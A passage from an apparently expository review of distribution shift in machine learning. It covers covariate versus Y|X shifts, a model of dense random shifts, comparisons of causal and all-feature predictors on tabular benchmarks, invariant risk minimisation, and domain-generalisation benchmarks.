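The graph still helps identify which variables were changed directly. In simulations with 100 variables, ten of which had been changed directly, Song and colleagues used the graph to find 95% of the ten on average. When they instead picked the ten variables whose own distributions had shifted most, they found 24%, because changes spread to variables downstream.

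### Which part of the relation changes in tabular data?

Most real datasets come without a reliable causal graph, so researchers running large studies of natural shifts ask the simpler question of whether a model loses accuracy because the inputs have changed or because their relation to the target has. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* using WhyShift, a benchmark they built from census records and data on taxi trips and traffic accidents.

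They divided each loss of accuracy with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new distributions of the inputs, and let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x in the two environments. These error rates can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places, so the method uses a shared distribution,

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

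which is large only where p and q both are. The total increase in error is then

(E_s[r_P] − E_p[r_P]) + (E_s[r_Q] − E_s[r_P]) + (E_q[r_Q] − E_s[r_Q]),

where E_s is an average over s. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and measures the Y|X shift. The other two measure covariate shift.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of workers in the old environment have office jobs and 20% work on farms, while in the new one 40% have office jobs and 60% work on farms. The model's error rate rises from 10% to 20% for office workers and from 20% to 25% for farm workers, so its overall error rises from 12% to 23%. The shared distribution has 64% office workers, and the three terms are 1.6, 8.2 and 1.2 points. The second term is the Y|X shift, which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

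The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for eight shifts. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the old environment predicted its accuracy in the new one, across many configurations of 22 learning methods.

| Prediction task | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from Y\|X shift | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
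| income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| income | mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

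Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling Californians by age, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural shifts. Among 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. In their introduction, they give the share of mainly Y|X shifts as 80%. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7,650 shifts between states.

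These figures are strong evidence against treating covariate shift as the normal case in tabular data. But they may overstate how common Y|X shifts are, because Liu and colleagues selected pairs with large losses. A flexible model with plenty of data may lose little accuracy under a mild covariate shift, so this selection could have excluded such shifts.

These percentages also don't measure how many mechanisms changed. If the inputs are the causes of Y and only Y's mechanism changes, the Y|X shift accounts for the entire loss even though the shift is as sparse as possible. A change in the frequency of a disease also alters the relation between symptoms and disease, as the pneumonia example showed. The 100% for taxi trips could therefore come from one changed mechanism or many.

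### Why images may behave differently

Liu and colleagues argue that Y|X shifts should be rarer in images and text than in tabular data. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the input contains most of what determines the label, and different labellers tend to agree. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, and the omitted factors vary from place to place.

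Bayes' rule shows why informative inputs help keep P(Y|X) stable. In the pneumonia example, a cough was only weak evidence of the disease, so the probability of disease given a cough changed greatly when the disease became more common. Suppose instead that an image is a million times as likely if the patient has the disease as if they don't. If the disease's frequency rose from 0.1% to 5%, the probability that a patient with this image has the disease would rise only from 99.9% to nearly 100%. P(Y|X) would barely change, even though Y causes X and has become fifty times as common.

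A stable P(Y|X) in image data is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned a causal mechanism or that few mechanisms have changed. Liu and colleagues measured only tabular data, so their benchmark does not test the contrast they draw with images.

### A model in which everything changes a little

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose an alternative to sparse shifts. They start from replication studies, in which several teams follow the same protocol but still get different data, probably because many small, unintended departures from the protocol affect every part of the distribution.

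Their model builds each environment by randomly reweighting a common target distribution P⁰:

1. Divide P⁰ into m equally likely pieces.
2. For environment k, give each piece j a random positive weight W_j^k, drawn independently of the weights of the other pieces.
3. Multiply the probability of each piece by its weight and rescale, so that the total is 1.

For any event A, this gives

P^k(A) = Σ_j P⁰(A and piece j) × W_j^k / (average weight in environment k).

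Two environments may give correlated weights to the same piece. California and Washington, for example, might both have more of certain kinds of people than the target does. The pieces need not correspond to variables or mechanisms, and reweighting them generally changes every factor in every factorisation, so causal mechanisms have no special stability in this model.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a central limit theorem for these shifts. Let φ be any function of the data with finite variance, such as a person's income or whether a patient has a disease. If m is large and each sample is much larger than m, the difference between the average of φ in environment k and its average in the target is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance

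Σ_kk Var(φ) / m.

The differences for environments k and l have covariance Σ_kl Var(φ) / m, where

Σ_kl = Cov(W^k, W^l) / (E[W^k] E[W^l]).

The matrix Σ doesn't depend on φ, so the same numbers, one for each environment and one for each pair of environments, describe the shifts of every possible average.

For example, suppose m = 100 and each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so that Σ_kk = 0.25. If an event has probability 50% in the target, its probability in the new environment will typically differ by 2.5 percentage points. The variance of the shift, Var(φ)/400, equals the sampling variance of an average over 400 random draws from the target. Even a million records from the new environment would therefore give estimates of the target's averages only about as precise as those from 400 draws from the target itself.

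The relation between X and Y shifts too. For people whose inputs fall in some group A, the average of Y changes by a random amount with variance

Σ_kk Var(Y | X in A) / (m P(X in A)).

The shift is larger in small groups and where Y is hard to predict. In the example, a yes-or-no outcome with even odds would typically shift by 7.9 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, compared with 2.5 points in the population as a whole. If the inputs almost determine Y, then Y barely varies among people with very similar inputs, and the relation hardly changes. The dense model therefore also implies small Y|X shifts in well-labelled images, so the contrast between images and tables does not show which account is right.

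### Evidence from 44 tissues

The theorem predicts a pattern in data from several environments. If we plot one dot for each of many uncorrelated functions with equal variance, with its shift in environment 1 on one axis and its shift in environment 2 on the other, the dots should look like independent draws from one two-dimensional normal distribution. They will lie close to a line if the two environments' weights are strongly correlated, and form a round or oval cloud with no slope if the weights are uncorrelated.

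Jeong and Rothenhäusler looked for this pattern in measurements of gene activity from 450 donors and 44 tissues, treating each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes, they calculated how strongly the two genes varied together in each tissue. The tissues followed a clear line in one part of their plot (R² = 0.708) but showed almost no linear relation in another (R² = 0.017).

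Neither figure tests the model by itself, because the model allows any correlation between environments. The high value also has other possible explanations. The dots show covariances rather than their differences from a common baseline, so gene pairs that behave the same way in both tissues would also produce a line. Many donors also contributed several tissues, so chance features of the shared donors could make two samples agree.

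Even a very sparse shift can produce a line. In the linear model of gene activity described earlier, suppose the noise in one gene becomes more variable in two tissues, by a different amount in each. Across all gene pairs, the changes in covariance in one tissue are then proportional to those in the other, so plotting one set against the other gives a straight line. This causal model therefore implies correlated averages of this kind, although Jeong and Rothenhäusler say that, to their knowledge, existing models of distribution shift do not.

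Their stronger evidence is that the standardised differences between other tissues and the brain's cortex closely followed a normal distribution, as the theorem predicts. If only one gene had changed, many pairs would not have shifted at all, and there would be no reason to expect a normal distribution among the rest. The result counts against shifts that change only a handful of mechanisms, but less clearly against shifts that change a small proportion of them. If the mechanisms of 5% of 20,000 genes changed, the combined effects of those 1,000 changes could also look normally distributed.

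### Training on California and Puerto Rico

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's second application uses census data to predict the logarithm of a person's income. The training data come only from California at first, then include a growing number of records from Puerto Rico. The model has to predict incomes in another state, where the available data include people's characteristics but not their incomes.

They compared three ways of weighting the training records. The first weights all records equally. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to individuals whose characteristics are common in the target state. Their own method gives one weight to all Californians and another to all Puerto Ricans, choosing the weights so that the mixture matches the target state's shares of about 500 occupations.

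For Texas, adding a few records from Puerto Rico reduced the error of all three methods. As more were added, the error rose again under equal weighting and importance weighting but stayed low under the new method. For Washington, records from Puerto Rico increased the error from the start under the two older methods, while the new method gave them a weight near zero. The other states followed one of these two patterns.

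Importance weighting fails here because it corrects only the inputs. A Puerto Rican whose age, education and job are typical of Texas gets a high weight, even though they may earn much less than a Texan with the same characteristics. The experiment shows that weighting whole datasets is useful, but it doesn't establish that the shift is dense. Giving less weight to Puerto Rico could help just as much if only the mechanism for income had changed.

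### Keeping what is invariant, or weighting whole datasets

If shifts are sparse, a learner should look for the relations that stay the same and rely on those. If shifts are dense, no relation stays exactly the same, so with enough data a method such as invariant causal prediction will reject every set of features and report nothing. In that case, the learner should keep all the features and combine the training environments so that their random differences from the target cancel as far as possible.

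Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that, when the learner gives each environment k a share β_k of the total weight, the expected excess error is proportional to the sum of β_k β_l Σ_kl over all k and l, where Σ_kl is an entry of the matrix above. Suppose one source has Σ_11 = 1 and a less similar one has Σ_22 = 4. The table gives the resulting error, up to a constant.

| Covariance Σ_12 | Better source alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
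|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 (80% and 20%) |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 (100% and 0%) |

A source that matches the target less well can still help if its differences from the target are unrelated to those of the better source. This may be why a little Puerto Rican data improved predictions for Texas. If both sources differ from the target in the same direction and the worse one differs more, the worse one adds nothing and should get no weight.

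Jeong and Rothenhäusler can find these weights without labels because one matrix governs all functions of the data. A mixture that matches the target's inputs should therefore also match the relation between its inputs and labels well. When they applied the method to the brain's cortex, it gave 78% of the weight to the frontal cortex, 17% to the cerebellum and almost none to fat tissue, which is at least anatomically sensible.

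In causal prediction, this step conflicts directly with the ICM principle. Two states could have the same mix of occupations but very different wages within each occupation, and matching occupations would not reveal the difference in wages.

Each remedy can fail badly under the other kind of shift. In the dust example, suppose the training environments have b = 1 and b = 0.8, and a new device reverses the scale so that b = −1. A model trained on any mixture of the training data predicts more damage when readings are higher, whereas the causal predictor's error stays at 1. Under a mild dense shift, though, discarding every feature whose relation to Y has changed slightly would lose useful information for little gain.

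### Can sparsity survive the evidence?

One reply is that many mechanisms may change a little while only a few change enough to matter. Budhathoki and colleagues take a similar view of large systems such as supply chains, where they think mechanisms always change. They measure each mechanism's contribution so that an analyst can concentrate on the few most important ones.

Whether the small changes can be ignored depends on whether they cancel. Suppose Y is the sum of 100 independent causes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of each cause moves by 0.1. With 100 records from each environment, the difference between a cause's two sample averages has a standard error of 0.14, so no single change would be noticeable. If the changes go up or down at random, the average of Y typically moves by 1, a tenth of its standard deviation. If they all go in the same direction, it moves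 by 10, a full standard deviation. The reply therefore works better for independent disturbances than for something like a recession, which pushes many variables the same way.

Another reply is that missing variables make sparse shifts look dense, as explained earlier. Liu and colleagues found an example in the same two places that Jeong and Rothenhäusler used for training. When they added how well a person speaks English to their income model, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy hardly changed in California but rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico. Much of what had looked like a difference in how people's characteristics relate to their income was apparently a difference in one characteristic missing from the model.

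The case study covers one pair of places and one well-chosen variable, and Liu and colleagues describe it as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. It still shows that a large Y|X shift can have a simple source. The reply would be more convincing if researchers chose the missing variable in advance and adding it also reduced losses in pairs of states they had not examined.

These replies make sparsity more plausible but harder to test, and Perry and colleagues already concede that testing it is difficult. An advocate can call any small change negligible and attribute any large set of changes to a missing variable.

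### What would tell the two models apart?

One way to test whether a shift is sparse is to collect more data and see whether the number of detected changes levels off, apart from a predictable share of false alarms. If the shift is dense, the number should keep rising until it includes every mechanism. In the example with 100 pieces, the typical shift of 2.5 points would be indistinguishable from noise with 100 records from each environment but clear with 10,000. The test requires a fixed graph and, as far as possible, no hidden common causes.

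Researchers could also check whether large changes in P(X) tend to occur alongside large changes in P(Y|X). In the dense model, the same number Σ_kk sets the scale of both. Under the ICM principle, if X causes Y, the sizes of the two changes should be unrelated. The comparison would need environments that are similarly far apart in space or time, because places with little shared history may have had more time to diverge in both.

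Experiments with known interventions could show whether the existing diagnostics can detect sparsity. Jeong and Rothenhäusler judge the fit of their model by checking whether the shifts look normally distributed and whether any pattern remains after weighting. Those checks should fail for cells that differ by a single gene knockout. If they passed, the normal distributions in the tissue data would be much weaker evidence for dense shifts.

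Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect some real shifts to combine a few large changes with many small random ones, but they leave models of such shifts to future work. When the graph is known, researchers can already look for this pattern by using Budhathoki and colleagues' additive formula to rank the mechanisms by contribution and calculate how much of the total divergence the largest few account for. A share near 100% would support the strong form of the SMS hypothesis for that shift, while a share no larger than the fraction of the graph's mechanisms that those few make up would support the dense model.

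## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

Researchers can test one practical claim of the causal account without knowing whether a shift is sparse or dense. They can train one model on the causes of a target and another on all available features, then compare the two in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks. Allowing for statistical error, the model with all the features was at least as accurate in every task.

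### Sorting the features of 16 datasets

In each task, a model uses tabular data, usually about people, to predict an outcome such as whether someone has diabetes, receives food stamps, votes or dies in hospital. Each dataset covers several environments. In the diabetes task, these are groups of people who identify with different races.

Most of the features have ordinary meanings, so Nastl and Hardt could sort them into three categories with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

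- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** this set contains all the causal features, as well as those that plausibly affect the target but may also be affected by it.
- **Anticausal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and it is hard to argue for the opposite direction.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal. The set of strictly causal features is often small, as in these five tasks.

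| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on these sets of features. They used boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for robustness to shifts and, where the data allowed, five causal methods. For each method they tried 50 settings and kept the one most accurate on held-out data from the training environments.

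### Accuracy in old and new environments

Using all the features gave the best accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, and the arguably causal features beat the strictly causal ones. Both results held in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, the causal features carried so little information that the models essentially predicted the more common answer for everyone.

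Nastl and Hardt found that in seven tasks, the model with all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than the causal predictor did. The causal predictor lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, where it made the same prediction for everyone. The accuracy of a constant prediction changes only if the frequency of the outcome changes, so this kind of stability is of little use.

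Reddy and colleagues give average accuracies for up to eight of the same tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's categories. Each cell of the table shows accuracy in the training environments, then in new ones. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst-performing group in the training data.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosted trees | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
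| neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |

Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings per method instead of choosing the best, so small differences mean little. In new environments, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all the features for two of the three methods, which is at most weak evidence against Nastl and Hardt's conclusion. The strictly causal features did worse than the other feature sets by a much larger margin. Most of the causal predictor's disadvantage therefore came from leaving out features that may well be causes, not from leaving out effects and other correlates.

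In all five tasks with anticausal features (effects of the target), adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in new environments. Used alone, the anticausal features were no better than a constant guess, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

### Why did the other features help?

The shifts may have been too mild to favour causal predictors. As the dust example showed, leaving out an effect of the target helps only if its relation to the target changes a lot. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did best only after a strong shift. The benefit from anticausal features on real data fits this explanation. But mild changes in the effects of the target don't explain why the causal predictors themselves lost about 11 points of accuracy on average in Reddy and colleagues' results.

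Missing causes explain more of the evidence. A model with four or five causal features leaves out most of what determines a person's income or survival, and other features can supply some of the missing information. For example, Reddy and colleagues suggest that a state's economic policies affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps. In simulations with a hidden common cause, they found that adding features affected by that cause reduced both the error and the Y|X shift.

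Their evidence that hidden causes are responsible in real data is weaker. They measure the Y|X shift by how much information the environment gives about the target once the features are known, and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight datasets. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so the true values can't exceed 1. The estimates may still reflect some real shift, but they are too large to be credible.

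The target's mechanism may also differ between environments. States set different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household can qualify in one state and not in another. Nastl and Hardt compare their results with research finding that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. When the mechanism differs, the causal predictor has no special protection from the shift, and using effects of the target as inputs can help correct its errors.

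The outputs of causal discovery algorithms are consistent with this. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for features with a stable relation to the target, reported causes in only one of six tasks. It should report none if the target's mechanism changes or if the environments differ too little. A change in an unrecorded cause looks the same as a change in the target's mechanism, so these data can't distinguish the two.

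Errors in sorting the features are a less likely explanation. Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check for such errors. They removed one causal feature at a time, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these feature sets did significantly better in new environments than the full set. The search was close to exhaustive for the smallest dataset, whose seven features have 128 subsets, but covered a tiny fraction of the possible subsets for the largest datasets.

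The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in new environments rose when the model's inputs excluded the skill that the question tested, such as rounding numbers. The skill clearly affects whether the student succeeds, so leaving out a cause helped here. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but it would make sense if some skills were much harder for students in one environment than in another.

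They also suggest a theoretical reason for using all the features, which is that the best classifier in one environment is the best in all if each environment is a reweighting of the others and no case gets zero weight. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the target, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have a high income, and a new environment doubles the weight of those who don't. The share with a high income falls to 43%, so the best prediction changes from yes to no. If the original share were 90%, it would fall only to 82%, and the best prediction would still be yes. Y|X shifts can therefore be common in tabular data without changing the best yes-or-no prediction for most people.

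### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing causal features by hand is impossible when the inputs are pixels, because no single pixel is a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn suitable features from data that come from several environments. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w makes predictions from them. The method looks for the pair that minimises

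Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the link between cows and green pasture varies between countries, so features that include the background violate the condition. Features that describe the animal's shape can satisfy it.

The condition comes from causal invariance. If the mechanism that produces the target Y is the same in every environment, then so is the average of Y given its causes, and the same classifier is optimal in every environment when the representation Φ extracts those causes. IRM assumes less than invariant causal prediction, which also requires the errors to have the same distribution in each environment, so IRM still works if the target is noisier in some environments than in others.

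Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment at each step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ make the prediction itself, multiply its output by a number w, and measure whether changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the loss:

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ (slope of R^e(wΦ) at w = 1)²].

If the slope is zero, rescaling the prediction does not improve it in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

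Their illustration has the same graph as the dust example, X1 → Y → X2. X1 has variance v, Y is X1 plus noise of variance v, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have v = 10 and v = 20. The table compares the causal predictor with an ordinary regression on the pooled data.

| Predictor | Error at v = 10 | Error at v = 20 | Total penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
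| X1 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.06 X1 + 0.94 X2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The pooled model is far more accurate in training, but its error has no upper limit if an intervention changes X2. The causal predictor scores better than the pooled one on the penalised objective only if λ is above about 41. A researcher who chose λ by testing on held-out data from the two training environments would set it to zero, because the pooled model does better there. The researcher would need information beyond these data to decide whether future shifts justify the loss of accuracy.

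### How many environments does IRM need?

According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee covers linear models trained in sufficiently diverse environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments a classifier needs. In their model, each label produces some features whose relation to it is fixed and d others whose relation to it varies between environments. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of E environments.

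If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than changeable features. With as many or fewer environments, its solution relies on the changeable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model using only these features can then satisfy IRM's invariance condition and have a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

Changeable features can look stable, as in this invented example. Suppose two background features, greenness and sunlight, have the averages below for pictures of cows. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign, and the spread is the same everywhere.

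| Environment | Greenness | Sunlight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| new | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each feature varies between the two training environments, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both, so IRM would accept the sum as invariant. In the new environment, that relation is reversed. If there were a third training environment with averages of 2 and 2, no weighted combination of the two features would be equally informative in all three, so IRM would no longer accept the sum. Real images can have many changeable background features, but a typical benchmark has only a few training environments.

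The result is worse for nonlinear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. In an environment that differs enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the changeable correlations reverse. The objective excludes such predictors only when the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones. The proof shows that the objective permits this failure, but it does not show that training will usually produce it.

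The variety of the training environments matters as well as their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes tests on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. Baseline algorithms did well in two environments where the correlation had the same direction and badly in a third where it was reversed. Adding another training environment with the usual direction left a large gap between typical and worst accuracy, while adding one with a reversed correlation made the gap much smaller.

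### Benchmarks from 2020 to 2026

By 2020, researchers had reported that many methods for generalising to new environments beat ordinary training, but the tests used different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, which initially compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, with three ways of choosing a model's settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best methods across the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote the paper, concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, such as λ.

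More recent results are mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares ten methods on PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in four visual styles. The table shows accuracy on each style for five of the methods.

| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 95.9% | 86.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
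| IRM | 95.8% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| Fishr | 97.7% | 87.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| SAGM | 96.4% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| GMoE | 98.9% | 89.9% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

IRM did worse than ordinary training, with the largest gap on sketches. Fishr, which encourages the training gradients to vary in the same way in every environment, did slightly better than ordinary training, so some methods based on invariance can help. GMoE had the best average, but it uses a different architecture that divides the computation among several small networks, so its lead is not evidence for a particular training objective.

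Progress is still hard to establish. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and introduces a common test like DomainBed for models that combine several types of input, such as images and sound. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical pictures. If so, a high score is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar environment.

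Nastl and Hardt compared IRM and four related methods with ordinary models on the eight tabular tasks that had enough training environments. None of the five methods did better than an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. Their accuracy usually fell between that of ordinary models using the causal features and that of ordinary models using the arguably causal features. The five methods may have relied on similar features, or they may have been weak predictors.

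### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Defenders of causal methods reply that most benchmarks don't test the failure these methods are meant to prevent. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern means the benchmark contains no harmful change in the shortcuts a model might use. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed the pattern.

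In the dust example, a benchmark could show the advantage of leaving out the breathing test only if the test became nearly useless or its correlation reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that non-causal correlations must reverse or become weak enough in the new environment.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. This shortcut will improve the model's score if the test set contains mostly treated patients, but the model can miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

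Averages can also hide such failures within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models for each of seven test settings. They then searched the new environment for a subset of examples on which models that did better in training did worse. The table shows the largest subsets with a clear negative correlation (−0.3 or below).

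| Test data | Examples in the new environment | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all examples and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In the camera-trap photographs, the selected animals were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, unlike the well-lit animals in the training data.

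The search was designed to find subsets with negative correlations, so it was likely to find some. But the negative correlations held when the researchers checked each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it, while random subsets kept the positive correlation. The pattern therefore reflects something systematic about the examples, though not necessarily a shortcut. For example, if another hospital labels borderline X-rays differently, a model that has learned the old hospital's rule more accurately will make more errors on them. Causal features don't protect against this kind of change in how labels are assigned.

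The reply is also less convincing for tabular data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues criticise benchmarks with accuracy on the line, but Liu and colleagues found only a weak relation between old and new accuracy in several of their tabular shifts, including the shift between California and Puerto Rico in income prediction. A weak relation doesn't prove that shortcuts are to blame, because changes in the target's mechanism can also cause one. Nastl and Hardt's tasks, some of which come from the same census data, may contain large shifts that causal features can't handle.

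Both sides can be right, because they want benchmarks for different purposes. Nastl and Hardt's results are evidence about what to expect from natural shifts between groups, places and periods. Salaudeen and colleagues want tests that reveal whether a model would fail if a shortcut stopped working. Choosing only datasets where shortcuts fail is a fair way to test whether causal methods do what they are designed to do, but it can't show how often users will encounter such shifts.

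### Where causal features might help

Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal predictors help. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die if they stayed at home. In a well-known set of hospital records, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, apparently because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would wrongly predict that asthma lowers the risk for patients who stay at home. The other is predicting deaths in a hospital that has switched computer systems, which can change how staff record measurements without changing why patients die.

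Both problems involve a strong change in something other than the patient's underlying illness, as the theory requires. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on images, including the camera-trap photographs, but they found no tabular benchmark on which causal methods had a clear advantage. They argue that advocates of these methods now have to provide one.

Showing that causal predictors do better in a new environment requires comparing them with models that use all the variables. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only causal variables. Its developers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and report high accuracy on older patients. But they describe a direct comparison with models that use all the variables as not entirely fair, because the other variables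 may contain information that the causal ones miss. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of model would still need that comparison.

If the hospital can label some cases from the new environment, it doesn't have to choose its predictors in advance. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Their example is predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease should be safe to use. One symptom clearly looks different in the new population, but another may or may not. A researcher can train two models on plentiful old data, one with the uncertain symptom and one without it, then use a few labelled new cases to choose between them.

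Whether this works depends on how much the candidates' errors differ in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful method can exploit the better candidate if the old data are plentiful, the inputs are not too different, and the gap in error is at least of the order of log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of new labelled cases. If the gap is smaller, no method can reliably do so. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a gap of the order of 1/√n, which for 100 cases is roughly ten times as large.

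In the dust example, a few labelled workers would usually be enough to reject the two-feature model if the breathing test's relationship to the outcome reversed. If the test lost only a fifth of its sensitivity, the same comparison would favour keeping it, but it would take more workers to be sure. Kostin and colleagues show that, under favourable conditions, the number of new cases needed grows only with the number of features d, whereas learning from the new cases alone takes on the order of d/ε cases to come within ε of the lowest possible error. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that means tens of cases instead of thousands, provided that one of the candidate sets is invariant and predicts well.

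## Must a model learn causal mechanisms to handle many shifts?

Causal predictors have had little advantage under natural shifts in tabular data, but those shifts are a small sample of the ones a model could face. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that decides almost optimally under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was built or trained.

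### The decision problem and the shifts

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables in its environment. A known utility function scores the decision, given the state of the environment. For example, the agent might classify an image, with accuracy as the utility. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility possible.

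The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. For example, f might set every value to the same constant, add a fixed amount or swap two values. The agent must also handle mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is given the shift that has occurred and must decide without retraining.

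The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the environmental variables that affect its utility.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment. If one action were always best, an agent could succeed while knowing nothing.
- The list of environmental variables includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.

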